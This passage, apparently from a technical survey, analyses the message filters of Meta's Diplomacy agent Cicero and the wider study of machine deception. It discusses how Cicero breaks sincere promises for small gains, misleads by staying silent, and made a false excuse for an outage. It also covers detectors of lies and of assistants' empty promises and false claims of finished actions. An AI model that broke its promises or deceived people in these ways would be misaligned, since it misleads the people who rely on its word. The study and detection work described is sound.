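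With all 16 classifiers in place, the median length of messages in the third set fell by 7.3 per cent, but by only 1.7 per cent among messages of at least 30 characters. The classifiers apparently let through a larger proportion of very short messages but did little to shorten the rest. Length is a crude measure of vagueness, however, because long messages can also be vague.

A separate rule blocks any message of under 20 characters if it would be Cicero's first to the recipient that turn, or if Cicero's previous message to the recipient was also under 20 characters. It blocked 10 per cent of a sample of 1,330 raw drafts. Other simple rules blocked exact repetitions, rude language and about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", that tend to introduce claims about things outside the game. Together, the simple rules blocked about 15 per cent of the sample.

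### Checking a draft against the plan

The second main filter tests whether a message makes Cicero's planned move look less likely. It uses a model that predicts players' moves from the board and their conversations. Let a be Cicero's planned move for the current turn, meaning its orders for all its units, h the conversation so far, and m the draft. The filter calculates

Δ = P(a | h, m) − P(a | h)

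and blocks the draft if Δ is below −0.005, so a fall of more than half a percentage point is enough.

Suppose the model gives Austria's planned orders a probability of 0.40 before the message about Bohemia. Asking Italy for support suggests that Austria will make the move, so the probability might rise to 0.60, and the filter would pass the draft. If the draft instead said "I'm keeping my army in Vienna", the probability might fall to 0.05, and the filter would block the draft. But a friendly remark about the weather could lower the probability from 0.40 to 0.39 for no good reason, and the filter would block that too.

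The filter can catch a sentence that contradicts the plan only by implication, such as an offer to let Italy take Bohemia, because it doesn't have to extract a proposition from the draft or decide whether the draft makes a promise. However, the model has to connect the offer with the planned move.

Brown and colleagues calibrated the filter's threshold on 1,013 messages from five games against people. Experts found that 20 of these messages contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of the 20, a recall of 65 per cent, but also blocked 24 per cent of the other 993 messages, or about 238. Its precision was therefore about 5 per cent (13 of the 251 blocked messages). Bakhtin and colleagues describe the 24 per cent as a share of all messages, which gives almost the same precision. Of the roughly 762 messages that passed, 7 contradicted the intent, so filtering reduced the share of contradictory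 messages from 2.0 to 0.9 per cent.

The precision is low mostly because the fault is rare. Even if the filter had blocked only 5 per cent of the other messages, its precision would have been only about 21 per cent. The filter caught 13 of the 20 faulty messages, so its true recall could easily be as low as 43 per cent or as high as 82. The developers had again set the threshold on these same messages.

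A Diplomacy expert reviewed the filter's decisions in five games between copies of the agent and was fairly positive about the filter. Most of the blocked messages didn't clearly contradict the intent, but the expert described the bad ones as poor dialogue or "generic waffle". The expert found no case in which blocking a contradiction had lost Cicero an advantage. If this judgement is right, some of the false alarms did no harm, and the filter may partly have offset the classifiers' bias towards bland messages.

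The fixed threshold prevents the filter from catching lies about very improbable moves, and a recall figure doesn't reveal this weakness. If the planned move starts with a probability of 0.004, no message can lower that probability by 0.005, so the filter can't block even a flat denial. A player with many units has so many possible combinations of orders that each may have a low probability. Surprise attacks, which players have most reason to conceal, are also unlikely by nature. Brown and colleagues don't report how often the filter failed in this way. Measuring the relative fall in probability would avoid the problem but could make the filter more sensitive to small changes in very uncertain predictions.

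In the league games, this filter blocked 19 per cent of drafts. If the filter, the classifiers and the simple rules had all checked the same drafts and blocked them independently of one another, about a third would have passed all three, and Cicero would have needed about three drafts for each message.

### What the recipient might do with the message

A message can be sensible and consistent with Cicero's plan but still harm its chances. If Cicero is playing Austria and intends to attack Italy, a message that truthfully announces the attack gives Italy time to defend itself. Conditioning the language model on the intended move makes such leaks more likely. The third filter estimates how the recipient would respond to each draft and removes some of the drafts with the worst expected results for Cicero.

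The estimate starts with a model trained to imitate human players, which gives the probability τ(b | m) that the recipient will choose move b after reading message m. The planner then adjusts this prediction, on the assumption that the recipient wants to do well. In simplified form, the new probability is

π(b | m) ∝ τ(b | m) exp(Q(b)/λ),

where Q(b) is the score the recipient can expect from move b. The constant λ determines how closely the prediction follows the imitation model. If λ is large, the recipient behaves as people usually do after such a message, and if it is small, the recipient mostly plays the strongest move. The value of the message to Cicero is then

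V(m) = Σ π(b | m) u(a, b),

where u(a, b) is Cicero's expected score if it plays its planned move a and the recipient plays b.

Suppose Italy can either support Austria's move to Bohemia or attack Austria. After Austria's message proposing cooperation, the imitation model gives support a probability of 0.8. Italy's expected score is 0.15 if it supports and 0.20 if it attacks. With λ = 0.05, the adjustment reduces the probability of support to about 0.60. Austria expects to score 0.20 if Italy supports it and 0.12 if Italy attacks, so the message has a value of 0.168. If another draft adds that Austria's army is leaving Vienna undefended, and the imitation model then gives support a probability of 0.7, the same calculation gives that draft a value of 0.157.

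Cicero compares eight drafts in this way. If the best and worst values differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it discards the three lowest and picks one of the other five at random. The two drafts above differ by 0.011, so the filter would apply. Brown and colleagues chose these limits so that the filter would apply about 15 per cent of the time, so it removed roughly one draft in eighteen overall.

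Brown and colleagues wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. Removing only the three lowest-scoring drafts does this even if the ranking of the other five is unreliable. Choosing at random among those five avoids favouring drafts with mistakenly high scores, which was a problem when Nie and colleagues reranked BlenderBot's drafts.

To test the filter, Bakhtin and colleagues showed Diplomacy experts pairs of messages from 127 situations, with one message that the filter had kept and one that it had removed. When the experts had a preference, they chose the kept message 62 per cent of the time, somewhat more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The comparison measured the experts' opinion, not whether the kept messages led to better results in the game.

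The planner's adjustment is necessary because the imitation model confuses cause and effect. In one test position, the model gave a probability of about 94 per cent to England taking an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to take the army to Belgium instead, although England had not agreed to this. The model now gave Belgium a probability of 85 per cent. In human games, players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned to predict the move from the thanks. The adjustment corrects this by taking into account whether England would benefit from going to Belgium.

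The intent filter has no such correction and uses the same kind of prediction directly, so it could pass or block a draft because of a phrase that merely tends to accompany a particular move. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) gives another reason for caution about both filters. Its small model, fine-tuned on 20,000 turns from games with messages, was exactly right 18.3 per cent of the time without the messages and 18.2 per cent with them. In a related task, the messages raised its accuracy on other players' orders only from 47.0 to 47.9 per cent. GPT-6-Sol did better with messages, but it also improved when the researchers blanked out the text.

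These averages don't rule out large effects from a few important messages, and Cicero's prediction model had far more training data. But if most messages reveal little about players' moves, many changes of half a percentage point may be noise, which would help explain the intent filter's false alarms.

Together, the last two filters discourage Cicero from saying anything about its hostile plans. Denying a planned attack lowers the attack's predicted probability, so the intent filter tends to block the denial. Announcing the attack lets the victim prepare, so the value filter tends to remove the announcement. A cheerful message about another part of the map passes both filters and is consistent with Cicero's plan, but it can still mislead the recipient.

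### A contradiction that passed every filter

Brown and colleagues print a conversation in which Cicero contradicted itself despite the filters. Cicero was playing Austria, and one of the paper's authors was playing Italy. Cicero asked whether Italy could move its army in Venice to Piedmont and bring another army from Apulia into Venice. Italy said it was planning to. Later Cicero wrote, "I'm not a fan of the move to Venice," and asked whether Italy would hold there. Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested the move.

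The intent filter was poorly suited to this mistake. It checks a message against Cicero's own planned move, and both of these messages were about Italy's move. The planner also updates the intent after every message, so Cicero's preferences about Venice may have changed between the two. The second message would then have matched the current plan while contradicting the first. Cicero could have avoided the contradiction by saying that its plan had changed.

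Some of the 16 classifiers received the earlier messages, but none was trained on examples made specifically to contradict them. Such contradictions can still arise by accident when a number or a negation is changed. A commitment store would have allowed a more direct check. If it had recorded that Cicero had asked Italy to move to Venice, a critic could have compared the new draft with that entry.

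More recent Diplomacy agents can keep something like this record in ordinary language. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which lets any language model play the game, each agent summarizes its negotiations, with instructions to include the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. This separates the agent's promises from its plans, whereas Cicero's intent contains only the plan. A critic would also need entries for requests and suggestions to catch the mistake about Venice.

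### Games without the filters

Brown and colleagues removed the filters in simulated games, but not in games against people. In each simulation, one agent played against six copies of a simpler agent that imitated human moves and messages. They ran 280 games for each version.

| Version of the single agent | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0 |
| Without the nonsense filters | 35.8 |
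| Without intents or any filters | 35.5 |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4 |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7 |

The agent scored 3.8 points higher without the filters, probably because removing them let it send more messages. The imitation agents had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, and they responded to the number of messages almost regardless of content. Chance may also have contributed, since the difference is about twice the stated uncertainty of either score. Brown and colleagues conclude that games against imitation agents may be an unreliable test of changes to the dialogue.

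Changing the messages made little measurable difference in games against copies of Cicero. Sending four times as many raised the score only from 14.3 to 15.7 per cent, within the margin of error, and a version without intents or filters scored 14.5. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three of the seven could send messages. In some games these three wrote normally, in others only messages about moves got through, and in the rest the system replaced their messages with random ones from old games. The best condition gained them an estimated 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9, whereas playing France rather than Russia was worth 2.8 centres.

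If replacing every message with a random one hardly affects the result, the game score can't be used to measure the effect of removing a few contradictions. People are more likely to notice contradictions, but a fair test would need to compare Cicero with and without filters in many games with human players. The 40 league games used only one version. Cicero's success in them shows that its remaining mistakes didn't prevent it from winning, but it may have succeeded mainly because of its strategy, as Wongkamjan and colleagues argue.

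Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero still sent some messages that contradicted its plans or misdescribed the board. The five-minute limit on each round of negotiations may have made these mistakes harder for players to notice. No player sent a message during the games that showed they suspected Cicero was an AI.

### Listening for a confused reply

Several Cicero researchers also worked on *AUTOREPLY* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), which tried to detect nonsense in Diplomacy messages without a separate classifier. The method uses the dialogue model to estimate how the recipient would probably respond to a draft. If the model gives a high probability to a reply such as "I don't understand", the draft is suspect. Formally, reply r counts as a vote against draft x if P(r | x) exceeds a threshold for that reply, and the system flags the draft if there are enough votes against it.

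Experts first wrote replies by hand, including "you can't move there" and "you just said that". AutoReply searches for better ones automatically. It starts with an empty reply and adds one word or word fragment at a time, up to six. At each step, it keeps continuations that are likely after many nonsensical messages and much less likely after good ones. This removes replies like "sounds good", which can follow almost anything, and replies that fit only one mistake. Each reply's threshold is its highest probability after any of the good examples used in the search, so it raises no false alarms on those examples, but it may on others.

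Shi and colleagues tested the method on DiplomacyNonsense, a dataset from 13 games in which dialogue agents played each other. Experienced players labelled about 12 per cent of the messages as nonsense. The context is unusually long, averaging about 140 earlier messages. The test set has 588 messages, 70 of them nonsense.

| Detector | Precision (per cent) | Recall (per cent) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
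| 14 replies written by experts | 20.3 | 37.1 | 26.3 |
| 14 replies found by AutoReply | 19.9 | 58.6 | 29.7 |
| 2,805 replies found by AutoReply | 28.8 | 51.4 | 36.9 |
| Supervised classifier | 25.2 | 72.9 | 37.5 |

AutoReply's large set of replies and the supervised classifier have almost the same F1, but they would behave differently as filters. The classifier flagged about 202 messages and caught 51 of the 70 nonsense messages, while AutoReply flagged about 125 and caught 36. After filtering, 4.9 per cent of the remaining messages would be nonsense with the classifier and 7.3 per cent with AutoReply. The classifier is the better choice for an agent that can easily write another draft, but AutoReply would discard fewer good messages.

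These F1 scores aren't comparable with those from Cicero's tuning set, where nonsense was twice as common. Cicero's classifiers had an F1 of about 50 on that set. With the same recall and false alarm rate, their F1 would fall to about 30 on a set with 12 per cent nonsense, even though they would distinguish good messages from bad equally well.

AutoReply did better than the supervised classifier at detecting proposals of impossible moves, with an F1 of 27.3 against 17.5. Only 79 training examples were available for this fault, so AutoReply may be useful when labels are scarce. But it caught only three of the 14 such messages in the test set, while the classifier caught nine and raised many more false alarms. With so few messages, one or two different results could change which method scored higher.

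Some of the useful replies are surprising. AutoReply's best single reply, judged on the validation set, was "that is an excellent idea actually", with a test F1 of 29.2. The best human-written reply was "that's stupid", with an F1 of 23.5. When Shi and colleagues kept only the 82 automatic replies that contained phrases such as "can't" or "makes no sense", F1 fell from 36.9 to 24.6. The probabilities of the replies evidently help detect nonsense in ways that the replies' meanings don't explain. This makes the method hard to interpret, since an editor can't tell from an expected compliment what to fix.

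Some of that information can be spurious. With only 50 good examples, AutoReply selected "thanks turkey" as a sign of nonsense, because many of the bad messages were addressed to Turkey and none of the good ones were. The full method also requires a lot of computation. Finding the replies took 200 graphics processors about a day. Applying them all to the roughly 5,300 training and validation messages took the same processors about an hour, or more than two processor-minutes per message. Using a single reply takes much less computation but is less accurate.

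Cicero's developers used a similar idea to clean their training data. To find turns in which a player had probably lied, they had a dialogue model estimate how likely someone was to send a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn. They removed the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores before training the model that labelled messages with intents. Unlike AutoReply, this check had access to the moves the players had made.

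## Comparing promises with moves in Diplomacy

Cicero's intent filter compared a promise with its plan at the time. But Cicero replanned after every message, so it could break a sincere promise a few minutes later.

### How a sincere promise gets broken

The planner gave some weight to what Cicero had said. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, it chose the move a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 ln τ(a).

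Here u(a) is Cicero's expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would choose move a after the same conversations. People often do what they just said they would, so promising a move usually raises its τ.

The weight of 0.003 makes this term little more than a tie-breaker. If the move that keeps a promise is 30 times as likely as the move that breaks it, keeping the promise is worth 0.003 × ln 30, or about one percentage point of expected score. Cicero will break the promise for any larger gain, in a game where the average score is 14.3 per cent. If the promised move is 1,000 times as likely, Cicero will break the promise for a gain of just over two points. The term also rewards playing like a human, not honesty, so it favours betrayal in positions where people usually betray each other.

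Suppose Cicero is playing France. Its army in Paris can move to Picardy, or to Burgundy on the German border.

| Event | u, Picardy | u, Burgundy | τ, Picardy | τ, Burgundy | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The turn begins | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Picardy |
| Germany asks France to stay out of Burgundy, and Cicero agrees | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.60 | 0.02 | Picardy |
| Italy tells Cicero that Germany's army is leaving Munich | 0.180 | 0.195 | 0.60 | 0.02 | Burgundy |

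Cicero's promise to Germany matches its plan, and the intent filter passes the promise because it makes the move to Picardy look more likely. Then Italy's news makes Burgundy more valuable, since an army there could take Munich next. With the extra term, Picardy is worth 0.178 and Burgundy 0.183. Cicero changes its plan, writes nothing more to Germany, and moves to Burgundy when the turn ends. On the next turn, Germany sees a French army beside Munich and learns that Cicero broke its promise.

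To prevent this, a critic would have to record the promise in a commitment store and compare every new plan with it, because no check on the message could have worked. If a plan conflicted with the promise, the system could reject the plan or have Cicero tell Germany that it had changed its mind. Telling Germany would openly retract the promise, but Cicero's value filter would tend to remove such a message.

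### Turning messages into orders

Finding out how often this happens requires comparing players' messages with their moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues, whose games among copies of Cicero showed that its messages had little effect on the result, also ran 24 games between Cicero and people. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The human players knew that at least one opponent was a program. Cicero won 20 of the games.

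Their method first translates each message into abstract meaning representation (AMR), a graph that records who does what to whom. Annotators had prepared 8,878 training examples from earlier human games. Half contained no move, as in "Lemme think about your idea", and only 598 specified a move in full. Most of the rest left out details that players could see on the map. When England writes "I will support you there", for instance, the reader has to work out which fleet will give the support and where "there" is.

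A standard AMR parser scored only 22.8 out of 100 on such messages, measured by how much its graphs overlapped with the annotators' graphs. Training on Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9, and adding information about the sender and recipient raised it to 65.4. Replacing pronouns with country names and spelling out abbreviated place names brought it to 66.6.

The comparison with the orders is then simple. Let a be an action that appears in a message, and let Fᵢ be the final orders of player i. If i says they will do a, or agrees to another player's request for it, they break a commitment when

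a ∉ Fᵢ.

Persuasion also requires the recipient's original plan. If i suggests action a to j, whose plan before the conversation was Iⱼ, then i has persuaded j when

a ∈ Fⱼ and a ∉ Iⱼ.

The people in these games entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation. For Cicero, the researchers used its logged intents.

Experts checked the broken-commitment detector on 4,792 messages and found 28 real broken commitments. The detector flagged 39 messages, 20 of them correctly, so its precision was 51 per cent and its recall 71 per cent. One false alarm came from a conditional promise. Italy agreed to retreat to Budapest if another player drove its army out of Serbia, but the parser interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia. The detector also looks back only one message and can't check a promise of alliance, because an alliance isn't an order.

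| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken commitments (per cent) | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76 | 10.9 |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57 | 7.0 |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Person to person | 1.5 | 21.1 |

The detector flagged nearly the same number of broken commitments per game for each copy of Cicero (about 1.3) as for each person (about 1.4), and about half of these flags are probably wrong. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive than Cicero. This is true per message, but Cicero sent about 205 messages per game, while the average person sent 107.

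People and Cicero each tried to persuade others in about 8 per cent of their messages. When the recipient was human, people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero. The definition of success may put Cicero at a disadvantage, because it excludes suggestions that the recipient had already planned to follow, and Cicero prefers to suggest moves that the recipient is already likely to make.

### Lies and changes of mind

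A broken commitment isn't always a lie, so to record lies, someone has to ask the speaker. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) did this in 12 Diplomacy games between people, collecting 17,289 messages. The players used a chat program that held back each message until its sender had marked it as true or a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. The instructions described lying as saying what you know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. A message that mixed truth and lies counted as a lie.

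Senders marked about 5 per cent of their messages as lies. Recipients were bad at spotting the lies, with an F1 score of 22.5 out of 100, even though many were experienced players and some had played over 100 games.

The people who played against Cicero labelled their messages in a similar way. They marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies, about 5.3 per cent of those they sent it, and 45 of their messages to each other, or 2.0 per cent. They also suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from people. These rates are weak evidence about Cicero's honesty, because the players' suspicions were unreliable. In messages between people, they caught five of the 45 lies, and their other 157 suspicions were wrong. By the end of a game they could usually tell which players were Cicero, and they may have distrusted it because it was a machine.

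The labels also show that people break promises they didn't regard as lies. In one game, Germany asked a human France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked the message as true, and then moved to Burgundy. In another, a player marked "Yeah I am holding London" as true and then moved the army in London to Edinburgh. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent and judged 16 to be lies, but the senders had marked only three of those as lies. Some senders may have labelled carelessly, but others had probably changed their plans, as Cicero did in the example.

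### Whether Cicero was honest

Cicero's developers wrote that they had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) rejected this claim in *AI Deception* and called Cicero "an expert liar". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeated their charge of premeditated deception. The two sides disagree partly about what happened in the games, but mostly about what honesty requires.

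Bakhtin and colleagues treat a message as honest if it matches the speaker's current plan. They write that basing messages on the move Cicero intends to play "maximizes Cicero's honesty". They labeled the training data with the same aim. If a player wrote "I won't attack Belgium" and then attacked it, the label was meant to show the move described in the message rather than the attack. The dialogue model could therefore learn from a lie without learning to contradict its plan.

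Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. They look for patterns of behaviour and don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. They say that a speaker who makes an honest commitment must be honest when making it and must then keep it. Cicero's design addresses only the first condition.

Park and colleagues' main example is meant to show that Cicero failed even that one. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would come to England's aid if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it had already agreed to the attack when it made its promise to England.

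The order of the messages shows that the second promise conflicted with the first, but not that Cicero had devised a trick. The planner chose moves only for the current turn, and the later moves in an intent came from a model that imitated people. An offer of help against some future invasion may therefore have come from that imitation rather than from a plan. Park and colleagues can reply that England was deceived either way, and that Cicero gained from it.

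A critic could have caught this conflict by comparing the promise to England with all of Cicero's other promises. The conversation with England contained no conflict by itself.

In another game, Cicero played Austria and clearly broke a non-aggression agreement by attacking Russia. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. That may not have been the real reason, because the dialogue model received Cicero's planned moves but not the planner's reasons for them.

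Park and colleagues also report that when Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, it explained its absence by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The statement was false, but comparing Cicero's messages with its planned moves can't detect this because the statement wasn't about a move. The excuse is also weak evidence of systematic deception, since a model trained on human chat can produce one like it without any strategy.

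The move to Burgundy in the worked example shows how much depends on the definition.

| Source of the test | What the test compares | Result for the promise about Burgundy |
|---|---|---|
| Bakhtin and colleagues | The message with the plan at the time | Honest |
| Peskov and colleagues | The message with what the speaker knew | Not a lie |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues | The message with the final orders | Broken commitment |
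| Park and colleagues | The message with the plan and with later actions | Honest when made, but not kept |

The developers' claim is defensible if it means that Cicero's messages usually matched its current plan, but misleading if readers take it to mean that other players could rely on Cicero's promises. Park and colleagues also quote a statement that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, which is harder to defend. When the planner breaks a promise for an extra percentage point or two, it chooses the attack deliberately, even if the promise was sincere. But the examples in *AI Deception* come from selected transcripts and don't show that Cicero betrayed people more often than they betrayed each other, and the games of 2024 suggest that it did not.

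### Misleading by saying nothing

In the Burgundy example, Cicero misleads Germany most at the end of the turn, when it has changed its plan and stays silent. A critic that checks proposed messages cannot detect this, because there is no message to check.

A separate model, which Bakhtin and colleagues call the message scheduler, determined whether Cicero wrote to a given player or stayed silent. It was trained on human games and used the board and the conversations, but not Cicero's intent. If people go quiet before attacking someone, a model that imitates them will tend to do the same.

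The developers found that the scheduler sent too few messages, so they added two rules. In the first two years of the game, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tried to write to a player whenever its initial plan included helping that player, receiving their help, or attacking a common enemy with them. The second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5 per cent of the later turns. No similar rule made Cicero write to a player it was about to attack, so its silence could be a sign of danger.

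Cicero could also mislead by choosing what to talk about, because its filters pass truthful messages about other parts of the map. If France also plans to send a fleet towards England, it can discuss the fleet with Germany at length and leave Germany with a false belief about Burgundy.

Peskov and colleagues count strategic omissions as deception, but they label only messages, so their data doesn't record when a player deceives by not writing at all. Measuring this would require asking players what they expect their neighbours to do. A critic could approximate it by running whenever the plan changes and treating silence as an option. It would look up what Cicero has told each player and check whether saying nothing would leave any of them relying on something that is no longer true.

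### Offers that are too good to be true

A player who receives a promise can't read the sender's plan, but can ask what the sender would gain by breaking it. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector called CTRL-D on this idea. It uses an AMR parser to extract a proposal, which consists of an action âᵢ that the sender requests from the recipient and an action âⱼ that the sender promises in return. Cicero's value function, which estimates each player's future score after a set of moves, then provides three numbers:

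- **Bait** = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ) is what the recipient gains by accepting, if the sender keeps the promise.
- **Switch** = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ) is what the recipient loses if they accept and the sender breaks it.
- **Edge** = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) is what a treacherous sender gains when the recipient accepts.

The recipient's planned move aᵢ is sampled from Cicero's policy, and aⱼ is a move the sender might make instead of keeping the promise.

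Suppose Germany asks France to move its army out of Burgundy and promises to leave its own army in Munich. France expects a score of 0.20 if both armies do this, 0.17 if it keeps to its own plan and Germany stays put, and 0.11 if it leaves and Germany attacks. Bait is 0.03, France's gain from accepting if Germany keeps its promise, and Switch is 0.09, France's loss if Germany breaks it. If Germany expects 0.22 from attacking when Burgundy is empty and 0.16 otherwise, Edge is 0.06, the amount its attack gains from France's leaving.

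Many honest offers have the same pattern, because cooperation generally involves trusting someone who could profit from betraying you. CTRL-D therefore combines the three numbers with a representation of the message's text from the language model BERT, and a small neural network makes the decision.

Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the network on about 1,800 messages from the human deception dataset and tested it on 1,000 others, including 80 lies. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, prompted in two ways. In direct judgment, the model received the message, the board and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender, and classified the message as deceptive or not. In alignment judgment, it flagged a message if at least half of the proposed orders differed from Cicero's prediction. The earlier detector in the table is a neural network that Peskov and colleagues trained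 on the conversation and the players' relative strength.

| Detector | Precision (per cent) | Recall (per cent) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0 | 23.8 | 38.0 |
| CTRL-D with proposals extracted by hand | 96.0 | 30.0 | 45.7 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 9.5 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Llama, alignment judgment | 14.7 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Earlier detector by Peskov and colleagues | 26.3 | 17.1 | 20.7 |

CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, 19 of them lies. With so few flags, its true precision could be as low as 75 per cent, though that would still be far above the others. Its one false alarm was an offer that Germany made to Russia and kept, although Germany could have gained by breaking it. Llama's direct judgment was little better than flagging messages at random, which would have given a precision of 8 per cent. It flagged 45.5 per cent of all messages and tended to treat any difference from Cicero's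 predicted orders as a sign of deceit, although a player usually has several reasonable moves.

The comparison doesn't show how much the value function contributed. CTRL-D learned from examples of lies in this dataset, while Llama received only instructions, and there is no result for the network with the text alone. Llama 3.1 8B is also an old model, and a current one might do much better.

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal that the parser could extract. Correcting the parser's errors in the other 20 by hand let CTRL-D catch only about five more. Most of the missed lies were about something other than moves, such as loyalty or a player's reasons, so better parsing can't help much.

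The researchers also tried the detectors on games from Meta's data, where nobody had labelled the lies. Reviewers compared the flagged messages with the senders' final orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4 per cent of messages with a precision of 72.7 per cent, and alignment judgment flagged 6.6 per cent with a precision of 28.2 per cent. Per 1,000 messages, CTRL-D found about ten deceptive ones and raised about four false alarms, while alignment judgment found about 19 and raised about 47. CTRL-D's precision isn't directly comparable with the 95 per cent in the first test, because a sincere promise that the sender later abandoned counts as deceptive here but not in the players' own labels.

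High precision suits warnings to human players, who would soon ignore a system that flagged every second message. Wongkamjan and colleagues intend the warnings to add friction, so that the player stops to think about a suspicious offer. They haven't yet tested whether the warnings help people in live games.

The same calculation could also work as a critic for the speaker. Before promising to stay out of Burgundy, Cicero could estimate how much it would gain by moving there after Germany had relied on the promise. If the gain exceeded the point or two for which its planner abandons promises, the critic could block the message. This would stop promises that Cicero was already likely to break, but not the one in the worked example, where breaking the promise became worthwhile only after Italy's message arrived.

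## A guard against promises an assistant cannot keep

Cicero could have kept its promise about Burgundy, but an assistant that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to, because it won't be running tomorrow unless its user writes. TechRadar describes a similar case in which ChatGPT told a user that the first stage of a long transcription was in progress. After several failed attempts, it said that it couldn't keep working offline.

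Tang and colleagues built a checker for promises an assistant cannot keep. They used it to measure how often language models make these promises, and then to guard against them.

### Empty promises, missing calls and false claims

A promise is feasible if, when its condition holds, the agent can take some sequence of actions that fulfills it within its time window. Otherwise it is an empty commitment, which can fail in three ways. In these examples, Dana's assistant can still only read calendars and edit invitations.

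- **Capability.** The agent has no tool for the action. "I'll email Tom the agenda" fails because the assistant can't send email.
- **Temporal.** The action is due at a time or event when the agent won't be running. "I'll message you the moment he accepts" fails in this way.
- **Agentive.** Someone else has to act, and the agent has no means of asking them. "A colleague will call you back" fails if the assistant can't contact any colleagues.

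Even a feasible promise may need a tool call, as when an assistant with a reminder tool promises to remind the user of something. Tang and colleagues call the promise anchored if the assistant calls the tool in the same turn. Otherwise the promise is unanchored, and the user gets no reminder.

An agent can also report an action as done instead of promising it, as in "Reminder set for nine". If no tool call in the turn set the reminder, this is a false action claim. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of agent failures. The agent misrepresented what it had done in 10.3 per cent of the reports and misrepresented its tools or capabilities in 3.1 per cent.

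The checker ignores promises that depend on the user's next message, because the agent will run again when that message arrives. It would ignore "Once you tell me the room, I'll add it to the invitation", a promise Dana's assistant could have kept but didn't. ChatGPT's remark about the transcription is a harder case because it doesn't report a finished action or explicitly promise anything, but the user reasonably took it to mean that work would continue.

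### From a sentence to a label

Suppose a user writes, "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning," and the assistant replies, "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." The checker first passes the exchange to a detector, a language model that copies out every promise that someone will act after the turn ends. Here it records that the assistant itself will act, that the trigger is a time, and that the assistant would have to run later and notify the user.

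The detector's input includes any tool calls in the turn, but not the list of available tools or information about when the assistant runs. It therefore can't rule out a sentence as a promise just because the assistant had no way to keep it.

Fixed rules then compare the detector's record with the assistant's configuration. A promise to act later requires a scheduler or a reminder tool. If the assistant has neither, the promise is classed as empty and the failure as temporal. Otherwise the promise is feasible, and the rules check whether the assistant called either tool in the same turn. A language model decides feasibility only when the promise needs an ability that the rules don't cover or the detector's confidence is below 0.5.

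A response judge, another language model prompt, receives the list of tools and answers five yes-or-no questions about the whole reply: whether it claims a finished action that no tool call performed, declines the request, tells the user how to get the result themselves, completes the task now, or mainly asks a question. A program combines these answers with the results of the rules and assigns the first label that fits from a fixed list.

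| Reply | No scheduler | Scheduler, but no call | Scheduler and a successful call |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." | Empty | Unanchored | Anchored |
| "Done, your reminder is set." | False claim | False claim | Anchored |
| "I can't set reminders, but your phone can." | Deferral | Over-refusal | – |
| "What time tomorrow?" | Other | Other | – |

The checker's first three labels (false claim, empty and unanchored) count as failures. A deferral is an honest answer to a request the assistant can't fulfil, while an over-refusal declines a request it could have fulfilled. An assistant that refused everything would have no failures, so Tang and colleagues report the over-refusal rate alongside the failure rate.

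### The test

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise. Of these, 93 were for reminders, and 50 each were for monitoring something, having a person call back, delivering something later, and remembering a fact for the next conversation. Each request came with a sentence or two of context, such as "I'm working through my bills tonight."

They gave the assistant five sets of tools. The first was empty. The second had basic tools such as a clock, a calculator and a document search. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to send tickets to a human team. All the tools were simulated and returned fixed results.

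The assistant played either a general helper or a support agent for an invented utility company. In half of the runs, its instructions included a short paragraph of facts about its runtime, for example that it could not act between messages. In the other half, it had to infer these facts from its tools, which Tang and colleagues consider the realistic case. These choices make 20 conditions. Four open-weight models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) each gave one reply to each request in each condition, for 23,440 replies in total.

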